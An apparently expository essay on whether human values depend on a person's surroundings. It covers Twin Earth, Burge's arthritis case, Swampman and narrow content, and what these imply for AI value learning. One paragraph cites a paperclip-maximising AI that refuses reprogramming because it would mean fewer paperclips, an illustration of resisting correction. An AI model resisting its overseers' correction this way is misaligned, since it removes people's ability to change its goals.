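# Do human values depend on the environment as well as the head, and what follows for value learning

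## What it would mean for values to depend on the environment

In the philosophy of mind, *content externalism* is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings, or on the thinker's history with them. The best-known arguments for it date from the 1970s and mostly concern beliefs and the meanings of words. If the view also holds for values, it matters to anyone who wants AI systems to act on what people care about. Suppose a reader with unlimited skill had a scan of every physical detail of a person's brain but knew nothing else, including where the person lives, how their neighbours use words, and what the person has lived through. Could the reader tell what the person values?

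If values depend only on the head, then a person's brain determines what they value. The claim that values also depend on the environment could mean several different things, some of them trivial, and most of the work in this debate is distinguishing between them.

### Values, desires and what would satisfy them

A *value* here is a lasting desire or evaluation concerning something a person cares about for its own sake. Wanting bus fare only to get a ride is not a value in this sense. A value's *content* is what it is about, which we express with the words after "wants" or "believes that". If Ilse wants the river to run clean, the content of her desire is that the river runs clean.

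Philosophers dispute what a desire is, besides a state with a content. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe two dominant conceptions, on which desires are either states that motivate or positive evaluations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire adds a variant of the motivational view, on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, whether or not it does. *Desire's Own Reasons* reports the view of the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that to want something is for the brain's reward system to constitute it as a reward. None of these views answers the brain-scan question. Even if every desire is a state of the reward system, we still have to explain what makes a particular state a desire for clean water and not for some lookalike.

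The *satisfaction conditions* of a desire are the states of the world that would fulfil it, just as the truth conditions of a belief are the states of the world that would make it true. *Desire's Own Reasons* adopts the simplest rule for these conditions, that a desire for x is satisfied if and only if x obtains. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue against a close relative of this rule, the principle that anyone who wants p has a desire that would be satisfied if p were true, however p came about. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk. If she drinks spoiled milk, she has drunk milk, but her desire isn't satisfied.

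If they are right, the words after "wants" are only a rough guide to what would satisfy someone. Two people who both "want milk" can then differ in what would satisfy them for reasons unrelated to their surroundings. Millie's aversion to sour milk, for example, may depend only on what is in her head. Such a difference is therefore not by itself evidence for externalism.

### Differences that require other differences

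The concept of supervenience makes the brain-scan question exact. A-properties *supervene* on B-properties when no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. But it has a different author and fetches a different price at auction, so authorship and price don't supervene on that arrangement. The question is then whether all of a person's values supervene on the state of her brain, as the colours do on the pigment, or whether some also depend on things outside it, as authorship does.

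*Content internalism* holds that content supervenes on what is inside the thinker, so two people who match on the inside must want the same things. Content externalism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* stresses that externalists claim only that what goes on inside the body does not *always* determine what goes on in the mind. Someone could be an externalist about the wish to be a good citizen and an internalist about the wish for a headache to stop. Externalists also need not believe in anything beyond the physical world, since a person's values might still supervene on the person and the surroundings taken together.

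The word "cannot" in the definition means that the internalist's claim covers people who might have existed as well as people who have. Presumably no two people have ever had exactly matching brains, so a claim about actual people alone would be true only because there are no such pairs to consider. It would be true in the same way that no two people with matching brains differ in height. This is why the arguments on both sides use so many imaginary duplicates.

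Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an old worry that such a pattern may only indicate that one thing determines another, rather than being the determination itself. Two people with matching brains but different values would refute the claim that the brain alone fixes a person's values, but showing that no such pair is possible would not explain how the brain fixes them.

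### Three kinds of dependence

People who say that values depend on the environment often mean that surroundings *cause values to form*. A girl who grows up next door to a choir comes to love choral singing, but on another street she might have come to love football. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes a strong hypothesis of this type, that human values are primarily social constructions, which exist as webs of linguistic associations in the cortex and are only loosely coupled to innate drives. Even this hypothesis is compatible with a "yes" to the brain-scan question, because the choir and the football club would leave different traces in the girl's brain, and a good enough reader could tell from them which she loves.

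A brain scan may be the best evidence of a person's values. The alignment researcher Linda Linsefors, in *How I think about alignment* (2022), considers whether one could bypass the brain and reconstruct a person's values from the genes, life history and evolutionary pressures that produced them. Linsefors doubts it, because much of what shaped a person, such as a childhood event or exactly how the brain grew, now survives only in its effects on the brain.

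The claim could also mean that a person's surroundings determine which outcome satisfies a value, while the value itself stays the same. For example, a citizen may care that whoever wins the most votes takes office. Whether Ahmed or Brown taking office would satisfy her depends on which of them gets the most votes, but nothing about her has to differ between the two cases. Almost every value depends on the environment in this way, and internalists can accept that.

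The controversial claim, and the only one that counts as content externalism about values, is that a person's surroundings are part of what makes a value the value it is. For example, two women with matching brains might live in different countries and each care about being a vegetarian for its own sake. Neither has ever thought about fish, and each would accept correction from people who know the word "vegetarian" better. The word rules out fish in only one of the two countries. An externalist could say that the women want different things, although nothing in their heads differs.

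One way to tell the citizen's case from the vegetarians' is to hold the outcome fixed. If two citizens both want the winner of an election to take office, a given result, with its count and its winner, satisfies both. But eating a particular plate of trout would go against what one of the women values and not against what the other does. An internalist will want to say that this difference is an illusion, and that both women are really in the citizen's position because they want to live by whatever rule their own community attaches to the word. Much of the debate is about whether values can always be redescribed this way, and whether the redescription is true to what people care about.

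The same history can cause a value and also help determine its content, so the two roles are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on externalism illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from another source would not be one. The sun is therefore both a cause of the burn and part of what makes it a sunburn, but the burn is still on the skin. Similarly, an externalist who thinks that how people in a country use a word helps make the woman's value what it is need not think that any part of the value is located outside her.

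### Goals on a hard drive

Linsefors's post assumes that a person's values are physically encoded somewhere in the brain, and holds that solving alignment requires a causal chain from that encoding to an AI's actions. A commenter objected that brains are "some sort of pointers to value", and that some of the content of values could be elsewhere, most likely in culture. Linsefors replied that the information in the brain includes pointers to things in the world, and that people can obviously care about more than their own brain states.

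The commenter thought that this missed the point, and gave an example to separate the question of where a value is recorded from the question of what it is about. Suppose the full statement of someone's goals is on an external hard drive, and the brain contains only the drive's name. Then studying the brain alone will not recover the goals; somebody has to read the drive. Now suppose the goals are in the brain, and the person values hard drives extremely highly. Then a brain scan is enough to learn this, without looking at any hard drives.

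People sometimes confuse what values are about with what they depend on. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that he cares about the actual state of the world, not his estimate of it, so an AI that tricks him into thinking things are great has not made them great. This means his values are about the world, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to look outside his head to find out what those values are.

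The commenter's notation makes the structure plain. Let u be a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state of the world a number, higher for states that are better by the person's lights. Let E be the environment. If the goals are on the drive, the person supplies only a rule t, something like "use the file on the drive with this name", and the utility function appears once the environment is put in:

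u = t(E)

The commenter distinguished this from the ordinary fact that how good an environment is depends on what it is like. Here, an environment E determines a utility function t(E), which we must then apply to an environment to judge how good it is. Applying it to E itself gives u(E) = t(E)(E), where E both supplies the standard and is judged by it. We can also use E's standard to judge a different environment E′, which we write as t(E)(E′).

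Suppose the file in E ranks worlds by how many songbirds they contain, while in another environment, F, a drive of the same name holds a file that ranks worlds by how many libraries they contain. Two people with matching brains, one in E and one in F, share the rule t. If E′ is a future with plenty of songbirds and no libraries, then t(E)(E′) is high and t(F)(E′) is low, so the two people disagree about how good E′ is.

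The everyday examples fit the same notation. The choir next door changes t by changing the brain. For the citizen, t returns the same u for every environment, and only the verdicts vary. The two vegetarians have the same t but different u.

The internalist can replace the rule that needs an environment with one fixed utility function, v, where v(E′) = t(E′)(E′), so that each world is judged by the drive it contains. As long as people stay in the environment that supplied their standard, v and t(E) give the same verdict, and nothing they say or choose about the world as it is will show which of the two they have. The verdicts can differ once the environment changes. If somebody wipes the drive and writes a file that gives every world the highest score, the new world gets the highest score under v, but under t(E) the old file still applies and the new world may be dreadful.

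The example stipulates the drive, so it shows only that goals could have this structure, not that human goals do. The commenter suggests that culture plays the part of the drive but doesn't argue for this in the thread. Some machines, though, would have the structure by design. The commenter's own case is a *corrigible* agent, meaning here an AI that gets the content of its goals from its environment. The commenter points out that it makes little sense to speak of such an agent pursuing its goals across many environments unless one expects the goals to vary with them.

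### Why it matters for value learning

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of having its designers specify it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose fixed goal is to make paperclips. If its owner decides they want staples instead, the AI will not cooperate, because being reprogrammed would mean fewer paperclips. So the owner tells the AI that the true utility function is in an envelope in a safe deposit box, and that it should maximise whatever the envelope says. The AI guesses paperclips, makes a few, and stops when the owner says it guessed wrong.

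The picture assumes that the envelope has a definite content but doesn't specify what evidence would reveal it. If internalism is true of values, everything needed is inside the person, so a learner could in principle find it by observing the person well enough. If externalism is true of some values, a learner could know every fact about the brain and still lack E.

### The positions

In ethics, "externalism" also names two views unrelated to this one. Externalists about motivation hold that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all moved to do it. Externalists about reasons hold that a person can have a reason to act that does not depend on anything the person wants. Each view is compatible with the claim that what people value depends entirely on their brains.

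There are three positions on the scan itself. Content externalists hold that a person's surroundings help determine what some of their values are about, and they argue from cases like Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different substance takes the place of water. Content internalists hold that what is inside a person determines what that person wants, at least in the sense of a *narrow content* that internally identical people must share. Defenders of the *extended mind* hold that some mental states are partly located outside the body, such as in a notebook. If that is true of values, the hard drive is more than a thought experiment. The extended mind and content externalism are logically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on externalism notes, and it is not unusual for a philosopher to accept one and reject the other.

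## The case that surroundings fix what a thought is about

Content externalism began as a claim about words. Philosophers had long assumed two things about meaning, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that nothing could satisfy both assumptions. The first was that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a term's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the term is true of (for "rabbit", all rabbits). If both assumptions hold, two people in the same psychological state must be using a word for the same things.

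"Psychological state" here covers only states that require nothing to exist besides the person in them. Being jealous of a neighbour doesn't count, because it requires the neighbour to exist.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes, rain and taps has a long, complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the planet's English speakers call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first take it for water, but after analysing it they would report that "water" on Twin Earth means XYZ.

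He then moved the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth, have the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. But Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O and his twin's is true of XYZ, so what is in their heads doesn't determine the word's extension. The date matters because if Oscar had learned that water is H₂O and his twin had learned that it is XYZ, their heads would differ, and an internalist could agree that they mean different things.

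Putnam explains how "water" could exclude XYZ before anyone knew what water was made of. He starts with how we might teach the word, by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water". The teacher assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what local speakers call "water", and would take the lesson back if it turned out to hold gin. What makes two samples the same liquid is a scientific question, and answering it may take a very long time. So an English speaker of 1750 who met XYZ might well have called it water, and would have been mistaken. In the same way, Putnam held, a metal that Archimedes could not have told from gold was still not gold, even in Archimedes' Greek. People use everyday tests of look and taste to pick out a local standard, but those tests don't define what it is to be water.

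A rival view gives "water" one constant meaning everywhere, something like "the local drinkable liquid". On this view, a liquid in a possible world W is water if it is the same liquid as what people in W call "water". On Putnam's view, it is water if it is the same liquid as what we call "water" in the actual world, whatever people in W call it. In the hard-drive example, the rival view corresponds to v and Putnam's view to t(E). In Putnam's story, E is the *home environment*, the surroundings in which a person acquired the concept.

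### Elms, beeches and experts

Some of the examples do not depend on hidden chemistry. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm", the word was true of elms and not of beeches. To rule out a subtle difference in his head as the explanation, we can imagine a duplicate of him on a planet where the two words are swapped. The duplicate means beech when he says "elm", even though his head matches Putnam's. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

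Other people make the difference in this case. Putnam described a *division of linguistic labour*, in which most speakers learn a word without learning a reliable way to tell what it applies to, and rely on the few who can tell. In his example, some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some have the job of testing whether a ring is really gold. The wearers don't need to know the test, because others in their community do. He compared words to steamships, which need a crew, rather than to hammers, which one person can use.

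Putnam mentioned in passing that most people care that their wedding ring is really gold and doesn't just look like it. They care about this difference even though they can't detect it themselves. Their concern is about gold, rather than anything yellow and shiny, presumably in part because other people can tell the two apart.

### From words to thoughts

Putnam described the two Oscars as having the same thoughts, and his conclusion was about what their words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge with extending that conclusion to the contents of beliefs and desires. In *Externalism and Norms*, Macdonald (1998) gives a short version of this step, based on the premise that a sincere speaker believes what she says. If Oscar and his twin say different things with the sentence "Water is wet", and both are sincere, they believe different things.

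The step is less simple than that, because a belief can change from true to false without any change in its content. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) gives the example of Alfred, who believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If the apple were replaced with one that looked identical but was rotten inside, his belief would be false, but his state of mind would be the same because he would be applying the same content to another apple. Burge thought that McGinn's 1977 argument established only this kind of difference between the twins. An externalist about content has to show that the twins differ in what they think, not just in what they are thinking about.

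In Burge's example, Adam, who knows no chemistry, thinks "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", and his counterpart on Twin Earth thinks the same words. Adam hopes that there is some water nearby. Burge argued that Adam's counterpart hopes for something else, which Burge called "twater" because English has no word for it.

Burge gave two reasons for denying that the counterpart has our concept of water. First, it is hard to see how he could have acquired it. He has never met any water, nor met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates ours. Second, if he did have our concept, many of his ordinary beliefs would be false, such as the belief that chemists in his country know the structure of water. Yet he formed his beliefs in the same way as Adam and gets on equally well with them, so there is no reason to count his false and Adam's true. Burge also imagined a joker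 telling both men that water lacks oxygen. If both believe it, Adam has a false belief, while his counterpart has the true belief that twater contains no oxygen. Unlike in the case of Alfred's apple, there is no particular object, such as a glass or lake, to which the two men could be applying a shared content.

In the same paper Burge disputed Putnam's suggestion that "water" has a hidden component like the word "here", so that it means roughly "the same liquid as the stuff around here". If it did, Adam could travel to Twin Earth, go on speaking English and correctly call XYZ "water", because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. By Putnam's own account, he would be wrong. The dispute matters because Putnam's suggestion would give internalists a reply. When Oscar and his twin each think "I have a headache", most people would say they are thinking the same kind of thought about different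 heads. If "water" worked like "I", an internalist could say that the twins also hope for the same thing, each relative to his own place.

Burge defends a limited kind of dependence. He allows that Adam could have the concept of water even if no water existed, provided his community had a chemical theory of it. He also allows that Adam could probably have the concept without other speakers, if he had interacted with water and held a few basic true beliefs about it. But Burge finds it incredible that someone as ignorant of chemistry as Adam could have the concept with neither water nor other speakers around.

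### Arthritis in the thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) presents a thought experiment that needs only a patient who misunderstands a common word, whereas Twin Earth needs an imaginary planet and a word for a natural substance. Burge's thought experiment has three stages.

In the first, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up his view, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

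The second stage changes only other people. The man has the same physical history from birth until he speaks to his doctor. He feels the same pains, and hears and says the same words. But doctors in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way.

In the third stage, Burge interpreted the second. He argued that the man in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis. Nobody around the man has a word that means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He believes that he has some other, broader condition in his thigh, and he is right. His body and its history are the same in both versions, but his beliefs and fears differ.

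The argument works wherever a person can have a thought involving a notion he only partly understands, so it applies to much more than water and elms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes Burge's list of other words that would have worked as well, including abstract nouns and words for artefacts, colours, social roles, historical styles and actions. The two women who care about being vegetarian are in the same position as Burge's patient.

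A natural objection is that the man has the same concept in both communities, a private one that covers thighs as well as joints. Tim Crane and others have argued for this view because the man's dispositions are the same in both. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, grants that such interpretations are consistent, and notes that Burge never offered his thought experiments as deductive proofs. But they require us to reinterpret what people say on a large scale. The man's statement would have been true, for example, and the doctor who corrected him would have been changing the subject. It is also hard to explain why the man gave in so easily if he was right about what he had in mind.

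Sawyer also stresses a later case from Burge that involves no misunderstanding. A man who knows what everyone says about sofas begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects, and he proposes sensible tests of his theory. His duplicate lives where the things that look like sofas are such objects and would collapse if anyone sat on them. Burge concludes that the first man has false beliefs about sofas, while the second has true beliefs about something else. People can form strange theories about anything physical, so the argument extends to every concept that applies to physical things.

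### The same brain with no past

In these cases a person's present and past surroundings go together. The philosopher Donald Davidson told a story in 1987 that separates them, which Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one notices the difference. Davidson held that it can't recognise his friends, because it never met them. He did not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts.

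Some theories of content support a verdict like this one by tying what a mental state is about to its history. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, whom Macdonald counts as externalists, developed such theories. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. On Millikan's approach, what a mental state is about depends on a function of this kind, which comes from a history of selection. On Dretske's, learning can also provide the function. An inner state that reliably accompanies food comes to control an animal's movements for that reason, and from then on it represents food. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on either approach nothing in its head is about anything yet.

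If Davidson is right, a scan of Swampman's brain would look just like a scan of a man who cares about his friends, even though Swampman would not care about them. Many people find it hard to believe that something that argues, jokes and asks for a drink has no thoughts. But an externalist can reject Davidson's verdict and still accept Twin Earth and the arthritis case, since neither depends on the claim that a being without a history has no thoughts. An externalist could hold the milder view that Swampman can't remember or recognise anyone, but acquires thoughts about the people and things around it as it deals with them.

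### Moving without noticing

If surroundings help determine content, a person who moves might change what they think without knowing it. Externalists and their critics study this through cases of *slow switching*, which Burge discussed in 1988. Suppose someone carries Oscar to Twin Earth while Oscar is asleep. When he asks for water the next morning, he presumably still means H₂O and is wrong about what is in the glass. But after he has spent decades drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who have never known anything else, his word "water" plausibly means what theirs does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge held that the change would be gradual, and that Oscar could not compare his earlier and later thoughts and notice where they differ.

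Paul Boghossian based a well-known objection on that last point. He argued that if Oscar can't tell by reflection whether he is thinking about water or twater, then externalism deprives people of a knowledge of their own thoughts that they seem to have. Burge replied that Oscar can know what he is thinking without knowing the conditions that make the thought possible. The thought "I am thinking that water is wet" takes its content from the thought it is about, so the two always match. Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that, given Burge's views about content, slow switching can still undermine this knowledge.

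There are two accounts of what happens to Oscar's concepts. On the first, the new concept replaces the old, and the content of his memories changes too. His memory of swimming in water as a boy becomes a memory of swimming in XYZ, which he never did. On the second, he keeps the old concept and gains the new one, and context settles which he is using. He might use the old one when he thinks of his childhood lake and the new one when he orders a drink. His memories stay true, but he can make mistakes in reasoning that he has no way of noticing. If he thinks that the lake held water and that this tap gives water, and infers that the two liquids are the same, his premises are true but his conclusion is false.

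The two accounts also disagree about what Oscar wants. Suppose he has always wished to see his childhood lake, long since dry, full of water again. On the replacement account, only filling it with XYZ would now satisfy his wish. On the addition account, the wish can still be for H₂O. The addition account seems much more natural for a wish he held long before the move, though replacement may be the better account of a wish he first formed afterward.

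### The premises that carry the weight

Apart from the appeals to history, the arguments share a structure:

1. Two people can match on the inside while their surroundings, or the habits of the speakers around them, differ.
2. In some such pairs, the same word applies to different things.
3. The words after "believes that" or "hopes that" give the content of a thought, and no one form of words correctly reports the thoughts of both people.
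4. The difference is in the content, and not just in the objects or places to which the two people apply a shared content.

It follows that content doesn't supervene on what is inside the thinker.

Many philosophers accept the claim about extensions because it strikes them as obvious. The New Statesman quotes Sawyer as saying "We're all externalists now." But Farkas (2003) reports in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* meeting a number of people who don't share the intuition about water, and experimental philosophers have found that people's intuitions about such cases vary.

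Farkas also argues that the claim needs support from the twins' own attitudes. Suppose Oscar and his twin did not care about the underlying structure of liquids and used "water" for anything clear and drinkable. Then "water" would be true of both liquids as either twin used it, even if one twin had encountered only H₂O. Otherwise, whatever happened to be around a person would shape their concepts, which has absurd results. Someone who had encountered only ring-necked ducks would have a different concept from someone who had encountered only tufted ducks, even if neither cared about the difference. She concludes that the externalist faces a dilemma. If a feature of the world matters to how a person classifies things, we can trace the difference in concepts to the person's own perspective, and if it doesn't matter, there is no difference in concepts.

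An externalist can accept most of this. Oscar's readiness to count as water only what shares the hidden structure of the local liquid may well be in his head, but it doesn't settle what that structure is. In terms of u = t(E), the twins share the rule t, and only E can supply the structure. Farkas anticipates this reply and says that it reduces Twin Earth to the familiar fact that words like "I" and "this" refer to different things when different people say them. The dispute then depends on whether "water" works like those words. Burge's example of the traveller is good evidence that the English word does not. But the twins might still share some way of thinking about their liquids that ordinary reports of belief don't capture, as most defenders of narrow content claim.

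### What counts as inside

Human bodies are full of water, so Oscar and Twin Oscar can't be physical duplicates, as the thought experiment requires. Philosophers usually treat this as a nuisance and pick another substance, but Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, thinks our willingness to ignore the problem is revealing. In her version, Twin Earth has a disease with exactly the symptoms of meningitis but caused by a different bacterium. In 1750 a sufferer on each planet thinks "meningitis is a dangerous disease". If the water case shows that the Oscars' thoughts differ, this case shows that the patients' thoughts differ too, even though the bacteria are inside their bodies.

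She argues that the twins no more need to be perfect physical duplicates than they need to wear identical neckties. Matching bodies also wouldn't be enough for an argument against Descartes, whom philosophers regard as the model internalist, because he did not think that the body determines the mind. She proposes that the "inside" is whatever the twins share when their situations are indistinguishable to them, so that someone who swapped places with a twin overnight would notice nothing.

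Externalists can easily answer the point about bodily water. *Other Bodies* recommends using aluminium or elms instead of water, since Adam doesn't ingest them, and the arthritis case changes nothing in the patient's body. Some externalists agree with Farkas on the larger point about location. McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, writes that space "doesn't come into it", and describes a case where the two planets have different mental illnesses that nobody there can tell apart.

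For the brain-scan question, though, the relevant boundary is the physical one. A thorough enough scan of a meningitis patient's body would find the bacterium. If every example of wide content were like that one, externalism in Farkas's sense could be true even if everything needed to know a person's values were inside the skin. In the elm and arthritis cases, some of what is needed is outside the person, so no scan of the person would find it.

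### From beliefs to values

Burge's conclusion, as Egan sums it up in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, covers desires as well as beliefs. This is because people use the same concepts in both. A woman wants her wedding ring to be gold, believes that the ring in the window is gold, and buys it. Her reasoning makes sense only if "gold" means the same thing in the desire as in the belief. So if her belief has wide content because of the concept of gold, her desire does too. Her duplicate, who lives where jewellers and chemists use "gold" for a different yellow metal, wants a ring of that metal, so a ring that satisfied one woman's desire would not satisfy the other's.

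Values would have wide content in the same way. Few people value H₂O for its own sake, but many value marriage, keeping a religious law, or a species of tree they couldn't pick out in a wood. People learn the words for these things from others and often only partly understand them, so on Burge's argument two people with matching brains could differ in any of these values. This inference assumes that a concept plays the same role in wanting as in believing. That can be challenged, because XYZ would quench Oscar's thirst as well as water does. The inference also leaves open whether "good" and "just" depend on a speaker's surroundings in the way that "gold" and "arthritis" do.

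## The case that what a person wants is fixed from within

Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar both wake up thirsty, and each fills a glass at the kitchen tap and drinks. On the externalist account, one man wanted water and the other wanted twater. But they made exactly the same movements, and it seems odd to explain them by two different wants. Internalists think the twins have something in common that better explains what they do, and some think this is what each man really wants.

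### The same walk to the tap

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this thought into an argument in 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* breaks it into premises, roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their contents.
2. A thing's power to cause effects depends only on what is inside it, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
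3. Wide content doesn't depend only on what is inside the thinker.

It follows that beliefs and desires must also have a content that duplicates share.

Two reasons to believe the second premise concern how causes work and how we compare them. First, causes act locally. The chemistry of a lake can't move Oscar's arm unless it first changes something in Oscar. Second, we can compare two people's causal powers fairly only in the same surroundings. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that a person on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, Oscar gets H₂O from his tap and his twin doesn't, but if they swapped kitchens, each would get what the other used to get.

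Burge rejected this premise. He agreed that causes act locally but denied that we must therefore classify them by local features alone. Even if a heart and an organ that pumps waste were so alike that a surgeon could swap them, it would be reasonable to count them as different organs, because we usually identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment. Burge also argued that working psychologists don't follow the premise, citing David Marr's theory of vision, but Segal and Egan dispute his reading of Marr.

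In 1991 Fodor retreated to a weaker premise. He allowed that some relations to the surroundings, such as those that make something a planet, affect what a thing can cause, but he held that wide content is connected to behaviour only by logic. For example, Oscar searches for water and his twin searches for twater, but a search counts as a search for water only if a thought about water is behind it. Wide content therefore determines what we call the search rather than explaining a difference in behaviour. By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

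Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, defends a similar conclusion without any general principle about causes. He varies the two sorts of content separately to see how each affects behaviour. If his trousers catch fire while someone watches, he and the onlooker both believe that Chalmers's trousers are on fire. Their beliefs have the same wide content, but he might jump into a river while the onlooker sits still. A child can also be agitated on Christmas Eve because she believes that Santa Claus won't fit down the chimney, though there is nobody for her belief to be about. Chalmers concludes that varying wide content makes no difference to what people do if narrow content is held fixed.

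This argument is strong as an account of why people act, but weaker as an account of what they want. A desire also has satisfaction conditions, and two people who behave alike could differ in those. A woman who wants a gold ring and is sold a convincing fake goes home as happy as if it were gold, but she hasn't got what she wanted.

### Knowing what one wants

Boghossian's objection from slow switching applies to desires as well as beliefs. After enough years on Twin Earth, Oscar might say that he wants what he has always wanted in the morning, and be wrong. Brian Loar used considerations of this sort to argue for narrow content. He argued that people seem able to tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, but they can't do this for wide content, so their thoughts must have narrow content as well.

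Burge replied that Oscar still knows the content of each thought when he has it. Critics object that to know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, and Oscar can't rule out that he is thinking about XYZ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an externalist answer, that this alternative isn't relevant because people don't get moved between planets. Peter Ludlow replied that relevant cases of switching are easy to devise. Emigration between the two countries that use "vegetarian" differently would be one, and it would change something that people really value. Another critic complains that externalists can't dismiss imaginary switches because they rely on imaginary planets themselves. This is less convincing, because an imaginary case can refute a claim about what is possible without being something we have to rule out before we know anything.

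Michael McKinsey argued that externalism would give people too much knowledge. Suppose Oscar can know just by reflecting that he wants water. Suppose also philosophical argument alone shows that nobody can want water unless their surroundings contain it. Then Oscar could work out, without examining his surroundings, that they contain water, which is absurd.

Most externalists reply that the second supposition is too strong, since a community with the right theory could have the concept without any water. On Burge's view, someone as ignorant as Adam could conclude at most that there is water or that there are other speakers. This is much less absurd, although still surprising to learn by reflection. Sawyer and Bill Brewer instead accept that reflection can give Oscar knowledge of what is around him.

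If people can have the concept of water where there is none, as the first reply allows, it is less clear what their surroundings contribute. Boghossian illustrated this with Dry Earth, a planet whose inhabitants are our duplicates but where the clear liquid in the taps and lakes is an illusion. They talk about "water" and seem to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's view that externalists must say implausible things about the content of these people's thoughts, and notes that externalists have replied.

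Neither argument from self-knowledge settles much about values, because internalists also have to accept that people often don't know what would satisfy their wants. Even if Oscar's want has a narrow content that he knows perfectly, he can't tell by reflection which of two clear liquids would satisfy it, because he would need to know which one fills his lakes.

Saul Kripke's example of Pierre makes a better case for narrow content, and it doesn't require imagining a second planet. Pierre grows up in France believing that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English by living there, and decides that London is not pretty. He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. Judged by their wide contents, Pierre's beliefs contradict each other, yet he has made no error in reasoning.

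The case extends to desires. Suppose Pierre also wants to live in Londres and to get out of London. A friend who knew only the wide contents of these desires would say that the first had already come true. To help Pierre, the friend must understand how things look from his point of view. The externalist Robert Stalnaker agreed that we need such a description, but he didn't think it had to be narrow. In his view, how the world is according to a thinker can depend on the thinker's surroundings as much as the words we use to describe it do.

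### What the twins might share

The simplest proposal is that the twins share a description, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here". But the meanings of the words in the description may also depend on the environment. Oscar might have a duplicate on a planet where masses of very fine sand look and behave like liquids. The duplicate's word "liquid" would apply to the sand, so the description wouldn't have narrow content either.

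Fodor's 1987 proposal, which resembles one Stephen White made in 1982, avoids descriptions. On this view, a narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The function for "I want water" yields a desire for H₂O when the context is Earth and a desire for XYZ when it is Twin Earth. The context has to include the person's home environment, or Oscar would start wanting XYZ the moment he landed on Twin Earth.

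Fodor himself noticed two difficulties. First, we can't say what a narrow content is, because the English words we would use have wide contents. Second, narrow content may not be content at all. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and each twin has the thought he would express as "Lake Superior is full of water." Oscar is wrong and his twin is right, so what they share isn't true or false by itself.

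Ned Block added that the function isn't well defined until we say what has to stay the same when we imagine a thought in another context. If only the mental symbol stays the same, the symbol for water will mean steel in some contexts. If the wide content stays the same, the function yields H₂O everywhere. Requiring the narrow content to stay the same would be circular, because narrow content is what we were trying to define.

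Chalmers's account avoids Block's problem by having Oscar consider hypotheses about his own world, rather than placing his thought in other contexts. Each complete hypothesis about what his world is like and where he is in it is a *scenario*, and Oscar works out what he should conclude if it is true. He should conclude that water is H₂O if his lakes turn out to hold H₂O, and that it is XYZ if they turn out to hold XYZ. This is compatible with Putnam's view that XYZ would not have been water if it had filled the lakes, because Putnam was describing what *would have been* the case, given that the lakes really hold H₂O. The narrow content of Oscar's thought is the pattern of conclusions he should draw across all scenarios. His twin and a duplicate of Oscar's brain in a vat should draw the same conclusions.

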